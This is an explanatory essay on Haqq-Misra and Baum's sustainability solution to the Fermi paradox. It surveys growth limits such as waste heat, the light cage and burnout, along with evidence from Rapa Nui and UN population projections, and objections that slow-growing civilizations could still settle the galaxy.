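# The sustainability solution to the Fermi paradox: why slow-growing civilizations might go unseen

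## What does the sustainability solution claim?

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that other civilizations would have spread through the galaxy by now and the absence of any sign of them. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) suggested that we observe no other civilizations because exponential or other fast growth cannot be sustained. A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage each year, and so doubles at regular intervals. Their proposal draws on environmental debates about how long a society can keep expanding when its resources are limited.

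If the sustainability solution is right, the lack of evidence for alien civilizations rules out only those that expand fast and keep doing so. Civilizations that grow slowly, or that grew fast and then collapsed, could still be out there.

### Hart's argument

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was, but he published nothing about it. According to Scientific American's *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox*, the argument that now carries his name came from Michael Hart and Frank Tipler, and David Stephenson introduced the phrase "Fermi paradox" in 1977. Haqq-Misra and Baum reply mainly to Hart.

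Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He thought the simplest explanation is that there are none in the galaxy. Rival explanations fall into four groups: interstellar travel might be infeasible, aliens might choose not to come, they might not have had time, or they might have visited but left no settlers.

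To counter the claim that interstellar travel is infeasible, Hart calculated how much fuel a ship would need. A ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 0.005 *Mc*², where *M* is its mass and *c* the speed of light. Fusing a mass *F* of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007 *Fc*². If the engines turn a third of that energy into motion, each tonne of ship needs 2.14 tonnes of fuel to reach cruising speed, so the ship and its fuel start at 3.14 times the ship's empty mass. Carrying fuel to brake as well multiplies the starting mass by 3.14 again, to nearly ten times the empty mass. Hart considered nine parts of fuel to one part of ship a modest requirement. He also suggested that crews might sleep through the long voyages, live far longer than we do, or raise several generations on board.

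Hart also argued that travellers have had enough time to cross the galaxy. Suppose we send expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, and each new colony later sends out its own. Without pauses between trips, the frontier would be roughly a sphere whose radius grows at a tenth of light speed, and it would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would about double that time. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old. If other travellers exist but have not yet reached us, they must have set out within the last 2 million years, after about 5,000 earlier periods of that length in which nobody did. Hart thought this was too large a coincidence to accept. Haqq-Misra and Baum cite other estimates of the crossing time, ranging from 1 million to 100 million years, which is still no more than one percent of the age of the galactic disk.

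Hart argued that alien behaviour can explain Fact A only if it holds for every species, at every stage of its history after it learned to travel between stars. A taste for spiritual contemplation might keep one species at home in one millennium, but a cause that works 90 percent of the time is not enough. Later writers called the failure to meet this standard the monocultural fallacy. The sustainability solution has to meet the same standard.

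### From human growth to alien growth

Haqq-Misra and Baum questioned Hart's reason for expecting expansion across the galaxy, not his travel times. Hart argued that aliens would have colonized the galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth", so his expectation is an extrapolation from a single species.

In *Where Have All the Aliens Gone?*, a column in the January 2010 issue of *Sky & Telescope*, Haqq-Misra and Baum wrote that the human population had grown from about 1 million to nearly 7 billion in 10,000 years. They described the same pattern of growth in a civilization that sends colonists to ten planets, each of which sends colonists to ten more. The eleventh round alone would add 100 billion settlements, which is the same order of magnitude as the number of stars in the galaxy.

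Real expansion would fall behind that multiplication, because once the inner colonies have no empty stars around them, only colonies at the edge can found new colonies. If the edge moves outward at constant speed, the volume of the settled sphere grows with the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential in the long run. Haqq-Misra and Baum's definition is loose enough to cover both exponential and cubic growth. They propose that we may see no aliens because intelligent civilizations cannot keep up "exponential or other faster-growth" for long.

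Haqq-Misra and Baum begin their argument by linking territory to consumption. The paradox concerns expansion through space and sustainability concerns resource use, so limits on consumption would restrain expansion only if the two rise together. They give three reasons to think they do. Large populations and damaged environments cause shortages, which drive people to migrate. Migration into empty land produces surpluses, which let the population grow again. And states with expansionist policies tend to grow in territory, population and consumption at once. These tendencies have been observed on Earth, but a civilization could in principle keep founding small colonies while its total consumption rose very little, in which case the link would be weak.

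Development is sustainable only if the consumption of resources does not grow faster than their production. On Earth, production is at best constant, because the planet has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a steady rate. Consumption that grows by a constant percentage will therefore eventually exceed it. Haqq-Misra and Baum extend this limit to other worlds using the same analogy between humans and aliens that Hart had used. They argue that aliens similar enough to us to expand as we have would also run into the same problem. Anyone who rejects the analogy also loses the main reason for expecting aliens to have filled the galaxy.

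The argument is also thin on interstellar growth. Haqq-Misra and Baum did not calculate the limits for a civilization with the resources of many planets, and soon after publication a reader of the blog Centauri Dreams complained that they had hardly explored growth and sustainability beyond Earth.

Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that a civilization that cannot keep growing fast either grows slowly or collapses. It may always have grown slowly, or it may have slowed down when fast growth became untenable. Either way, it would not have reached us yet. A collapse is a large loss of population or technology, and it may happen when the civilization occupies one planet, one planetary system or an entire galaxy. If a civilization once filled the Milky Way and then collapsed, we have missed the remains of what they call a "graveyard civilization". In their magazine version of the argument, such an empire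 rises and falls within millions of years, too briefly for us to have noticed in a history of billions of years.

Collapse on that scale requires strong assumptions. One commenter at Centauri Dreams argued that survivors thrown back to the Stone Age could rebuild in perhaps 10,000 years, a short time on a cosmic scale. Another doubted that many self-sufficient colonies, each with its own history, would all collapse. The slow-growth outcome avoids both objections and is more central to the proposal.

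### The two syllogisms

Haqq-Misra and Baum also state the dispute as a syllogism, borrowed from Freitas's *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985). It has three premises: if extraterrestrial intelligences exist, they are probably here; if they are probably here, we probably observe them; and it is not the case that we probably observe them. The conclusion is that they are not probably here, and therefore do not exist.

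Haqq-Misra and Baum revise the argument by replacing "extraterrestrial intelligences" with "faster-growth civilization" and dropping the word "probably". In their version, if a faster-growth civilization exists, it is here, and if it is here, we observe it. We do not observe one, so none is here, and therefore none exists. This conclusion does not rule out slow-growing civilizations or the survivors of collapsed ones.

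Haqq-Misra and Baum then call even the revised inference "still not logically valid", because nobody can prove that we have not observed a faster-growth civilization. This misuses the term. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, whether or not they are in fact true. Costa-Leite (2022), in *Formalizing the Fermi paradox and combining consistent explanatory hypotheses*, found Freitas's syllogism valid. It applies modus tollens twice, inferring "not *p*" from "if *p*, then *q*" and "not *q*". The revised syllogism has the same form, so it is also valid, and Freitas, Haqq-Misra and Baum are in fact doubting a premise.

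To support that doubt, Freitas estimated in 1985 that astronomers had left at least 99.999 percent of the space around the Sun unexplored for alien probes of 1 to 10 metres, and had not examined 99.96 percent of the Solar System's solid surface closely enough to find one. These figures arguably count against a different premise from the one Freitas had in mind. If a probe sits unnoticed in the asteroid belt, we still observe nothing, so the premise that fails is that we observe whatever is here. A small probe is also much easier to overlook than a settlement, and Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that, so far as we know, nobody has colonized the Solar System.

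Freitas also objected that "probably" has no place in ordinary propositional logic. It is easier to treat the silence, *E*, as evidence. *E* would be very unlikely if fast-growing civilizations had existed for long. It is close to certain if nobody else exists, and also if only slow-growing civilizations exist, given how little anyone has searched. By Bayes' rule, we update the odds of "slow growers only" against "nobody" by multiplying them by *P*(*E* | slow growers only) / *P*(*E* | nobody). That ratio is about 1, so the odds stay about the same. The silence is evidence against fast growth, but it gives no reason to prefer a galaxy of slow-growing civilizations to an empty one. Haqq-Misra and Baum have to rely on human history for that.

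### How the human evidence has aged

"The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox" uses the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert as its example of a society that did not expand exponentially. It cites only a 1985 chapter by Richard Lee for this and gives no population figures. The example shows that intelligent people need not live expansively, but it is less useful as a guide to civilizations with spacecraft. The !Kung San also share a planet with societies that spread across nearly all of it. The critic Keith Wiley later used the example to argue against the paper.

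The claim about finite resources has held up best, because Earth's mass and its supply of sunlight have not changed. However, this limit applies only to a civilization that depends on one planet, and Haqq-Misra and Baum allow that exponential growth might be safe until a civilization has colonized its whole solar system.

The example of Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, has held up worst. Following Jared Diamond's book *Collapse* (2005), Haqq-Misra and Baum wrote that resource depletion "is believed to have caused or significantly contributed to" a major fall in population there. In the usual telling, about 15,000 islanders cut down their forest, ran short of food and went to war, and by the end of the 1600s their population had fallen by 80 to 90 percent. European visitors in the 1700s estimated the population at only 1,500 to 3,000.

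Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, tested the collapse story with DNA. They sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains were in a French museum's collections. These people had probably lived after the supposed collapse and before the disasters of the 1860s. When a population shrinks sharply, later generations descend from few ancestors, which affects the pattern of genetic variants along their chromosomes. The team used that pattern to estimate the effective population size (roughly, how many people pass on their genes) over the previous 100 generations. It was lowest about 800 years before the 15 islanders were born, around when Polynesians first settled the island, and it rose steadily afterwards.

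The team then simulated many possible histories, with and without a second crash in the 1600s, and compared each with the real genomes. Histories in which only 10 to 50 percent of the islanders survived a crash did not fit. The best match had no crash and growth below 0.3 percent a year. The population did collapse later, in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders and smallpox then reduced their number to about 110.

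According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Easter Island's Ancient Population Never Faced Ecological Collapse, Suggests Another Study*, this result adds to a growing body of research against the collapse. However, Moreno-Mayar and colleagues studied population size and did not assess ecological damage. They accept that the island lost its trees, probably because of both the settlers and the rats they brought. A milder decline that most islanders survived is also harder to rule out. Diamond's book contains other cases, which Haqq-Misra and Baum mention without naming. But Easter Island, the only collapse they name, can no longer serve as their example. Its small society damaged its surroundings and carried on, which is closer to their slow-growth outcome than to their collapse outcome.

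Haqq-Misra and Baum don't say in either the column or the paper where slow growth stops and fast growth begins. The growth rate for the island that best matched the genomes was 0.2 percent a year, which is still exponential and doubles the population about every 350 years. The rise from 1 million to 7 billion people in 10,000 years, which they present as rapid expansion, averages less than 0.1 percent a year, although growth sped up steeply towards the end. Over the hundreds of thousands of years in Hart's argument, a rate of 0.2 percent would be explosive if nothing interrupted it.

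The population forecast has also changed. Haqq-Misra and Baum read slowing world population growth as a sign that humanity may be moving to a slower pattern of growth, and they cited a UN projection of a peak of around 9 billion in about 2075. Their figure matches the medium scenario in the UN Population Division's *World Population to 2300* (2004), which had the population peaking at 9.2 billion in 2075, as Catholic News Agency (2004) reported. The UN Population Division's latest main projections, *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), put the peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, with a slight decline to 10.2 billion by 2100.

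The peak in world population now looks about a billion higher and a decade later than in the paper. The UN's demographers put the probability of a peak within this century at 80 percent, up from around 30 percent a decade earlier. Women have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and more than half of all countries are below the 2.1 needed to hold a population steady without migration.

The likely peak in world population strengthens the case that a technological civilization can stop multiplying, but it gives less support to the idea that fast growth stops because it is unsustainable. The UN Population Division attributes the likely peak to falling fertility, not to exhausted resources, and a population of constant size can still consume more every year. A peak is also not necessarily permanent. UN News' *World population in 2300 could stabilize at 9 billion, UN estimates* reports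 that, under the 2004 projections, a quarter of a child more per woman would lead to 36.4 billion people in 2300, and a quarter of a child less to 2.3 billion.

### What the paper does not claim

In Haqq-Misra and Baum's account, a slow-growing civilization may be highly capable. It may send probes to other stars and even found colonies, but not fast enough to have filled the galaxy. A civilization that collapses may also survive in smaller numbers. Haqq-Misra and Baum give their explanation "a greater-than-zero chance" of being true, and they concede that sustained exponential growth might be possible even if no civilization in the galaxy has managed it. They base their advice on where to search and how humanity should develop on this modest claim.

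This modest claim is enough to show that seeing no other civilizations does not prove that none exist, but it does not explain why we see none. A civilization could fill the galaxy by growing fast and then slow down in time to avoid collapse. Haqq-Misra and Baum mention this possibility and set it aside because we observe no such civilization, but that absence is what needs explaining. They think humanity could make the transition to slower growth on Earth. If there have been many fast-growing civilizations, something must have kept every one of them from making the same transition at the scale of a galaxy.

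## What stops exponential growth, and at what scale?

Haqq-Misra and Baum argued that fast growth cannot last, but they did not single out a mechanism that ends it. Other researchers have proposed several, some before 2009 and some since. These mechanisms apply at very different scales. Heat could make a single planet uninhabitable within centuries, while the speed of light eventually limits the growth of a civilization that spreads between the stars.

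### How soon growth meets a limit

If a civilization uses an amount of energy *E*₀ this year and its use grows at a constant rate *g*, it will use *E*₀*e*^(*gt*) after *t* years. The time it takes to reach a limit *E*ₘₐₓ is therefore

*t* = ln(*E*ₘₐₓ/*E*₀)/*g*.

Because of the logarithm, raising the limit makes little difference. At 1 percent growth, a limit ten times higher buys only another 230 years.

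The usual limits for this exercise come from the scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Type I civilization uses the starlight reaching a planet, Type II the output of a star, and Type III that of a galaxy. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere: Luminosity and mass as limits to growth*, put humanity's present energy use at 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year. Starting from there, growth would reach each type after the following number of years:

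| | Joules a year | At 0.1% growth | At 1% growth | At 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 3 × 10²³ | 6,200 | 620 | 310 |
| Type II | 3 × 10³³ | 29,000 | 2,900 | 1,500 |
| Type III | 3 × 10⁴³ | 52,000 | 5,200 | 2,600 |

Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. At 1 percent annual growth, a civilization that starts at our energy use would need the whole galaxy's energy after 5,200 years, but by then it could have reached only a small part of the galaxy. Even 0.1 percent is too fast. In Hart's calculation, settlers cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Growing from our energy use to a galaxy's over that time would take an average of only 0.008 percent a year. These limits rule out sustaining a modern economy's growth rates over long periods, but not a slow advance across the galaxy.

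Kardashev did a similar calculation and treated it as a forecast. He saw no reason why growth should slow much. In a passage quoted in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024), he assumed growth of 1 percent a year and expected humanity's energy use to match the Sun's output in 3,200 years and that of 100 billion stars in 5,800. His times are longer than those in the table because he started from a lower energy use and set the limits somewhat higher.

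By convention, a Type I civilization uses 10¹⁶ watts, about 6 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. At 1 percent growth, energy use would reach that level in about 620 years and would equal all of that sunlight in about 910, but the growth would harm the planet before then.

### Heat on a planet

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and to radiate more it has to become warmer. In 1975 the German astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner used this principle to calculate when growth would have to stop. He allowed 1 degree of warming, assumed that energy use would keep growing by 7 percent a year, as it then did in Western economies, and arrived at a date of about 2050 (recounted in Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018, *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*).

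Mullan and Haqq-Misra repeated the calculation with worldwide data. Energy use grew by about 2.6 percent a year between 1850 and 2015, and by 2.0 percent a year from 1975 onwards. They also allowed 12 degrees of warming, their estimate of what people could physically survive. Earth would pass that limit in 2290 at the faster rate and in 2370 at the slower one. This heating is separate from the greenhouse effect, so switching to nuclear power would not prevent it.

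Solar power would not prolong exponential growth by much. Much of the sunlight that a panel absorbs would have warmed the ground anyway, but dark panels also absorb light that the planet would have reflected into space. With perfectly black panels, Earth would pass the limit in 2330 or 2430, a delay of only 40 to 60 years. Panels that reflect as much light as the planet does on average would cause no extra warming, but at the same growth rates they would cover the entire Earth sometime between 2350 and 2460.

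Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, studied Earth-like planets in general. They estimate that growth of about 1 percent a year would end habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years. In their model, the fractional rise in a planet's temperature is

Δ*T*/*T* = (1 + *H*/*S*)^(1/4) − 1,

where *H* is the waste heat and *S* the sunlight that the planet absorbs, both in watts per square metre. The power of one quarter appears because a warm surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. For Earth, *S* is about 238 and *H* is only about 0.04. Greenhouse gases from human activity currently add 2.7.

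Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6 degrees might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. Warming of about 42 degrees could put a planet into a "moist greenhouse" state, in which it loses much of its liquid water. They count time from the start of exponential growth, which for humanity means around 1800. If energy use instead grew by 1 percent a year from today's level, their formula gives 6 degrees of warming after about 620 years and 42 degrees after about 840. Humanity would therefore reach the first threshold at about the time it became a Type I civilization.

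Mullan and Haqq-Misra also calculate that a civilization on a single planet cannot get beyond 0.85 to 0.9 on a continuous version of the Kardashev scale, where 1 is Type I. This ceiling looks too low. A value of 0.9 means 10¹⁵ watts, or about 2 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. By their own formula, that warms the planet by only 0.6 degrees. The 12-degree limit they use corresponds to 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, slightly above Type I.

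A civilization that approaches the limit does not have to die out. Balbi and Lingam note that it could stop growing, or move its energy use into space, where it can shed heat over a much larger area. It could also delay overheating by shading the planet. A collapse that left survivors would also reduce the heating, because they would use less energy.

A growing civilization would reach the heat limit long before it could expand to other stars. The limit arrives within about 1,000 years, whereas Balbi and Lingam cite around 100,000 years to reach the nearest stars with chemical rockets and 10 million to 1 billion years to settle the galaxy. To keep growing, the civilization would first have to move its industry elsewhere in its own planetary system.

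### The light cage

Moving into space postpones the limits on growth but does not remove them. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that if humanity's energy use grew 2.6 percent a year, it would match the Sun's output by 3140 and the galaxy's by 4030. They dismiss the second date as impossible because nobody could settle the Milky Way in under 900 years.

In 2002 the engineer Colin McInnes worked out where exponential growth would have to stop. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, explains his argument and extends it. McInnes imagined a population that spreads through space just fast enough to avoid becoming more crowded. If the population grows at a rate *k* and its density stays constant, the volume it occupies must grow at the same rate. The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius *R*, so

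*R* = *R*₀*e*^(*kt*/3).

Differentiating this gives the speed of the settlement front, d*R*/d*t* = *kR*/3. The front has to move faster as the sphere gets larger. If *v* is the highest speed it can manage, it reaches that speed when

*R* = 3*v*/*k*.

With 1 percent growth and expansion at the speed of light, this radius is 300 light-years. McInnes called it the light cage and calculated that a population starting from a sphere the size of Earth would reach it in 8,000 years. Wiley thought an expansion speed of 5 percent of light speed was more realistic, since ships might travel at a tenth of light speed and each colony would need a few decades before it could send out more. The cage then shrinks to 15 light-years, a region with only 52 stars, but the population still takes 7,000 years to reach it.

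The population's starting point affects how long it takes to reach the cage, but not the cage's size. McInnes's starting point is generous because it assumes people could fill all of space as densely as they fill the Earth. Mullan and Haqq-Misra allow for the distance between habitable worlds. They find that if humanity grew by 0.87 to 1.23 percent a year, it would reach the cage in only about 800 to 1,400 years, at a radius of 230 to 330 light-years, after settling around 100,000 worlds.

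Exponential growth ends when a civilization reaches the cage, because the front can no longer speed up. The collapse McInnes expected follows only if people keep multiplying at the old rate, crowding each region until its resources run out. A population can instead follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Wiley argues that a civilization with a cage of 15 light-years would have to level off before it left home, because its first wave of ships could reach every star in the cage. He adds that humanity seems to be doing so. McInnes accepted that a civilization might limit its numbers in crowded regions and keep growing at the front, in which case it could fill the galaxy in a few million years.

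### Burnout or stabilisation

Waste heat and the light cage are physical limits, but Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose a limit that comes from how societies grow. They start from research by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wages, patents, crime and total energy use in cities rise faster than population. Some of these quantities grow roughly as *N*^1.2, where *N* is the population, so they increase by a factor of about 2.3 when the population doubles.

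If the resources available for growth increase in this way, the population grows faster than exponentially. In the model, it becomes infinite in a finite time, which Wong and Bartlett call a singularity. A real city would run out of resources first, so it must either shrink or innovate to start a new cycle of growth. The next singularity then arrives sooner, because the city is larger. With an exponent of 1.2, the interval between singularities halves whenever the population grows 32-fold.

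Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into a single global city with the same dynamics. Such a civilization will eventually need innovations faster than it can produce them and burn out. It can avoid this if it recognises the danger in time and chooses stability over growth, which they call "homeostatic awakening". They see small precedents in the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and in the reduction of nuclear arsenals after the Cold War. Expansion stops whether a civilization burns out or chooses stability, so they think their hypothesis may provide a theoretical foundation for the sustainability solution. They concede there is no evidence for it yet.

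Von Hoerner's work shows how forecasts of this kind can go wrong. As Mullan and Haqq-Misra explain, data up to the mid-20th century suggested that the population's growth rate was rising in proportion to the population. Von Hoerner extrapolated the trend and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. Instead, growth has slowed as people have had fewer children. Humanity has neither burned out nor collectively decided to stabilise, although Wong and Bartlett allow that a civilization might stabilise by accident.

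Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that a pattern in cities need not hold for a whole civilization. It does not even hold for all cities, since crime in Indian cities rises more slowly than population. They also dispute the historical evidence. Wong and Bartlett mention Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá as major cities that succumbed to crises, but other states absorbed much of their knowledge and resources. Jackson and Criado-Perez regard these crises as local reorganisations and hold that human civilization as a whole has never collapsed.

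Jackson and Criado-Perez add that governments can learn from each other's crises, as they did after the Chernobyl disaster. Burnout and stabilisation cannot explain the silence if some civilizations avoid both, so Jackson and Criado-Perez need only a non-negligible chance of continued growth. They do not claim that such growth is likely.

### Energy use and territory

Most of these limits apply to energy use or population, not to territory. The 2009 paper relied on a link between territory and consumption. Haqq-Misra, who co-wrote that paper, loosened the link in 2025 with Vidal and Profitiliotis.

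One framework describes a civilization by the energy it uses each year and the radius of the region from which it could obtain resources. It reinterprets the Kardashev scale as a "luminosity limit", the most energy a civilization could collect from starlight within a given radius. This limit rises roughly as the radius to the power of 1.5, but a civilization's growth need not follow it. A civilization can extend its reach while its energy use stays the same (exploration), or use more and more energy within the same region (exploitation). More speculatively, it could exceed the limit by consuming the matter of stars directly.

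Haqq-Misra and colleagues built ten scenarios for Earth in 1,000 years' time by combining different political, economic, social and technological conditions and discarding inconsistent combinations. In the "Golden Age" scenario, humanity uses only a third more energy than today but can draw on resources as far away as Neptune. Only one scenario, "Deus Ex Machina", exceeds the energy use of a Type I civilization.

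The scenarios show that a civilization could plausibly expand the region from which it can obtain resources much faster than it increases its energy use. If so, a limit on energy growth is not enough to keep it at home. But the scenarios are not forecasts, and a civilization could obtain resources from a region without settling it.

### A simulation of collapse and recovery

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) used the same ten scenarios to simulate how civilizations collapse and recover. Every year, a civilization's technology increases and its resources fall, each by a fixed amount. It collapses when the resources run out, or earlier if a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology, lies dormant for a number of years and restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

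Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times over 1,000 years, with small random changes to most of the parameters. Seven of the ten scenarios collapsed in every run. "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden" never collapsed, and "Transhumanism" avoided collapse in about two-thirds of its runs. On average, civilizations were active 38 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the scenario. In most of the seven that always collapsed, the outcome depended mainly on how fast the civilization used up its resources and what fraction it recovered afterwards. They conclude that consuming less may be at least as important as preventing disasters.

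However, they chose most of the parameters to fit each scenario's story, and they say their values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". The "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden" scenarios have a depletion rate of zero and no risk of disaster, so neither could have collapsed.

"Living with the Land" has the lowest score, 38 percent. Blanco and colleagues describe it as a low-impact society, and it uses a twentieth of the energy humanity uses today. Yet they gave it the highest depletion rate of all ten scenarios, 2.5 units a year. Its score follows almost entirely from arithmetic. A stock of 600 units lasts 240 years. The society then lies dormant for 100 years, the longest delay in any scenario, and restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years. Repeating this cycle gives 384 active years out of 1,000. With the depletion rate of the "Ouroboros" scenario, 1.3, and no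 other changes, it would be active for about 600 years.

The simulation also cannot test the sustainability solution's premise that fast growth causes collapse, because its resources run down at the same rate however quickly technology advances. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that they left out this feedback and did not model settlement of other planetary systems. They suggest that long dormant periods could help explain why we have detected nobody. But if civilizations are active 38 percent of the time, dormancy reduces the number we could detect at any moment by less than a factor of three.

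## Can a civilization that stops growing still fill the galaxy?

The main objection to the sustainability solution is that a civilization can spread without growing. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) argued in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* that a civilization whose planets have all stopped growing could still found a colony now and then, and that the galaxy is old enough for even rare launches to fill it.

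### How slow is slow enough?

A settlement front has to average only 3 kilometres a second, a hundred-thousandth of the speed of light, to cross 100,000 light-years within the galaxy's 10-billion-year history. Our interplanetary probes travel about ten times faster.

The number of settlements doesn't have to grow quickly either. Going from one settled star to 100 billion takes about 37 doublings. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) calculated in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* that, over 10 billion years, this is one doubling every 270 million years. That is equivalent to growth of 0.00000026 percent a year. At 0.2 percent a year, the rate that best matched the Rapa Nui genomes, 37 doublings would take only 13,000 years if nothing interrupted them. A civilization that set out just 1 billion years ago would have to advance its front and multiply its settlements ten times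 faster, but the front would still move no faster than our probes.

Hart's argument also doesn't need sustained exponential growth. If settlement spreads outward at a constant speed, the settled volume is proportional to *t*³, where *t* is the time since expansion began, so it grows at a rate of 3/*t*. That is 0.3 percent a year after 1,000 years, but only 0.0003 percent after a million. Once settlement reaches the top and bottom of the galaxy's disk, the rate drops to 2/*t*. The limit that Haqq-Misra and Baum describe applies to growth on each planet rather than to the number of planets settled.

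### Three demands

According to Wright and colleagues, anyone who uses sustainability to explain the silence must name a plausible mechanism that makes fast-growing civilizations collapse, show why that mechanism stops settlement as well as growth, and show why it affects every species and all of its colonies at all times. They think Haqq-Misra and Baum did none of these adequately.

They accept that even modest exponential growth soon reaches physical limits, but a civilization that reaches one might slow down instead of collapsing. Many civilizations on Earth have collapsed without permanently curbing human growth. A collapse that lasted ages by human standards could still be a short pause in settling a galaxy. Later work on waste heat gives a more definite mechanism for limiting growth than the 2009 paper did, but a civilization can respond to that limit too by levelling off.

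Their main objection is that sustainability arguments confuse population growth within one civilization with the spread of settlements across the galaxy. They compare interstellar settlement to the first human migrations out of Africa. Tribes on foot could keep founding new tribes as long as there was empty land, whether or not each tribe lived sustainably. By Haqq-Misra and Baum's own estimate, the world had about 1 million people 10,000 years ago. People had already reached every continent except Antarctica by then, so humans settled most of the Earth before their population grew fast.

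To find the longest time settlement could take, Wright and colleagues imagined a civilization whose technology never improves. Each colony launches one ship every 10,000 years. The ships travel at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, about 30 kilometres a second, and have a range of 10 parsecs, or 33 light-years. A trip to a nearby star takes roughly 100,000 years, so a colony launches about ten ships before the first one arrives.

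Stars near the Sun move relative to one another about as fast as these ships. Every 100,000 years or so, this motion brings a colony within range of new stars and carries its daughter colonies off in other directions, so settlement spreads the way one gas mixes into another. Without it, the colonies would soon run out of empty neighbours. Stars from the galaxy's halo pass through the disk about ten times faster, and ships could use their gravity to gain speed. Wright and colleagues conclude that settlers would fill the galaxy in 100 million to 1 billion years.

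Mature colonies in this model don't have to grow. Living sustainably would speed up settlement, because a colony that lasts a million years launches 100 ships, while one that ruins its planet after 10,000 years launches about one.

A stable population might still have reasons to leave. Wright and colleagues argue that crowding was never a good one, because ships could not carry enough people to relieve it. Small groups of Europeans settled the Americas and Australia for various social and political reasons once they had the means to cross the oceans. Centauri Dreams' *On Expansion into the Galaxy* (2005) reports a related observation by the physicist Claudius Gros that birth rates in industrialized countries are falling, and that people who want to expand into space give intellectual and emotional reasons for it.

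### The monocultural fallacy

Wright and colleagues named the monocultural fallacy and extended Hart's standard to the colonies of a single species. A shared culture depends on communication, and colonies many light-years apart wait decades or centuries for a reply. They would therefore develop separately, and no government could make them all stop launching ships. Wright and colleagues call a group of colonies with a common origin but no central control a "supercivilization". If the home planet chose to stop expanding, its colonies could keep going.

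But cultural change can also slow expansion. William Sims Bainbridge's *Computer simulation of cultural drift* (1984) modelled colonies whose cultures change at random. His simulated civilizations were irregular in shape, expanded more slowly than other models predicted, and left habitable worlds empty close to home. Although cultural diversity makes it unlikely that every colony will stop expanding, only a few may continue.

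### Wiley's objections

Wiley used Haqq-Misra and Baum's human example to argue against them. It was Western civilization, not the !Kung San, that spread over the Earth, because it expanded rapidly, and it did not collapse first. He suggests that natural selection may favour expansive civilizations in the galaxy too.

Europe's overseas expansion is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that fast expansion can cover a planet before it ends, but not that it lasts. Europeans have been expanding overseas for about 500 years, while settling the galaxy takes at least 100 million years in Wright and colleagues' model. A society can dominate a planet for a few centuries and still be living unsustainably, and if energy use kept growing at recent rates, waste heat would become dangerous within a few more centuries. Wiley grants that the comparison between planets and galaxies might fail,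 although he sees no reason why it should. In any case, Hart's argument requires only that somebody send the next ship, not that one society keep expanding, and the early migrations on foot are better evidence for that than the European empires are.

Wiley also argues that collapse cannot easily spread between stars. He defines the "interstellar transportation bandwidth" as the number of people who can move from one planetary system to another in a given time. In his rough example, a civilization needs 20 years to collect the fuel for one ship carrying 200 people. If it divides its emigrants among four neighbouring systems, each receives an average of 50 people every 20 years, which is hardly enough to overwhelm a planet. A failing world would not strip its neighbours of resources either, because moving people to resources is cheaper than moving resources to people.

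If colonies fail independently, a civilization becomes safer as it spreads. Suppose each of 100 colonies has a 90 percent chance of dying before it founds another. The chance that all 100 do is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But colonies with a common origin might share a dangerous technology or a habit of fast growth, and each could then reach the same limit even if collapse didn't spread between them. Wiley's calculation doesn't cover that possibility, though it does indicate that collapse is unlikely to spread from colony to colony. He concludes that sustainability can explain the silence only if nearly every civilization collapses before it settles other stars.

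### Are physical limits an exception?

An argument based on a physical limit can avoid the monocultural fallacy, because such a limit could apply to every civilization regardless of culture. Newman and Sagan (1978) made this argument in *Galactic Civilizations*, long before the fallacy had a name. They used an early version of the light cage, in which a population growing by 2 percent a year has to slow its growth after 500 years even if it expands at the speed of light. The same mathematics applies on every planet, whatever its biology or customs, so they argued that all long-lived civilizations must keep population growth very low.

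That argument about growth is convincing. To show that settlement would also be slow, Newman and Sagan used equations from population biology that describe how animals disperse from crowded places to emptier ones. In one version of their model, each planet's population grows to the most the planet can support, and a settlement front from the nearest other civilization would take 30 million years to reach Earth. In another version, populations don't grow, and the front would take 13 billion years, longer than the galaxy has existed.

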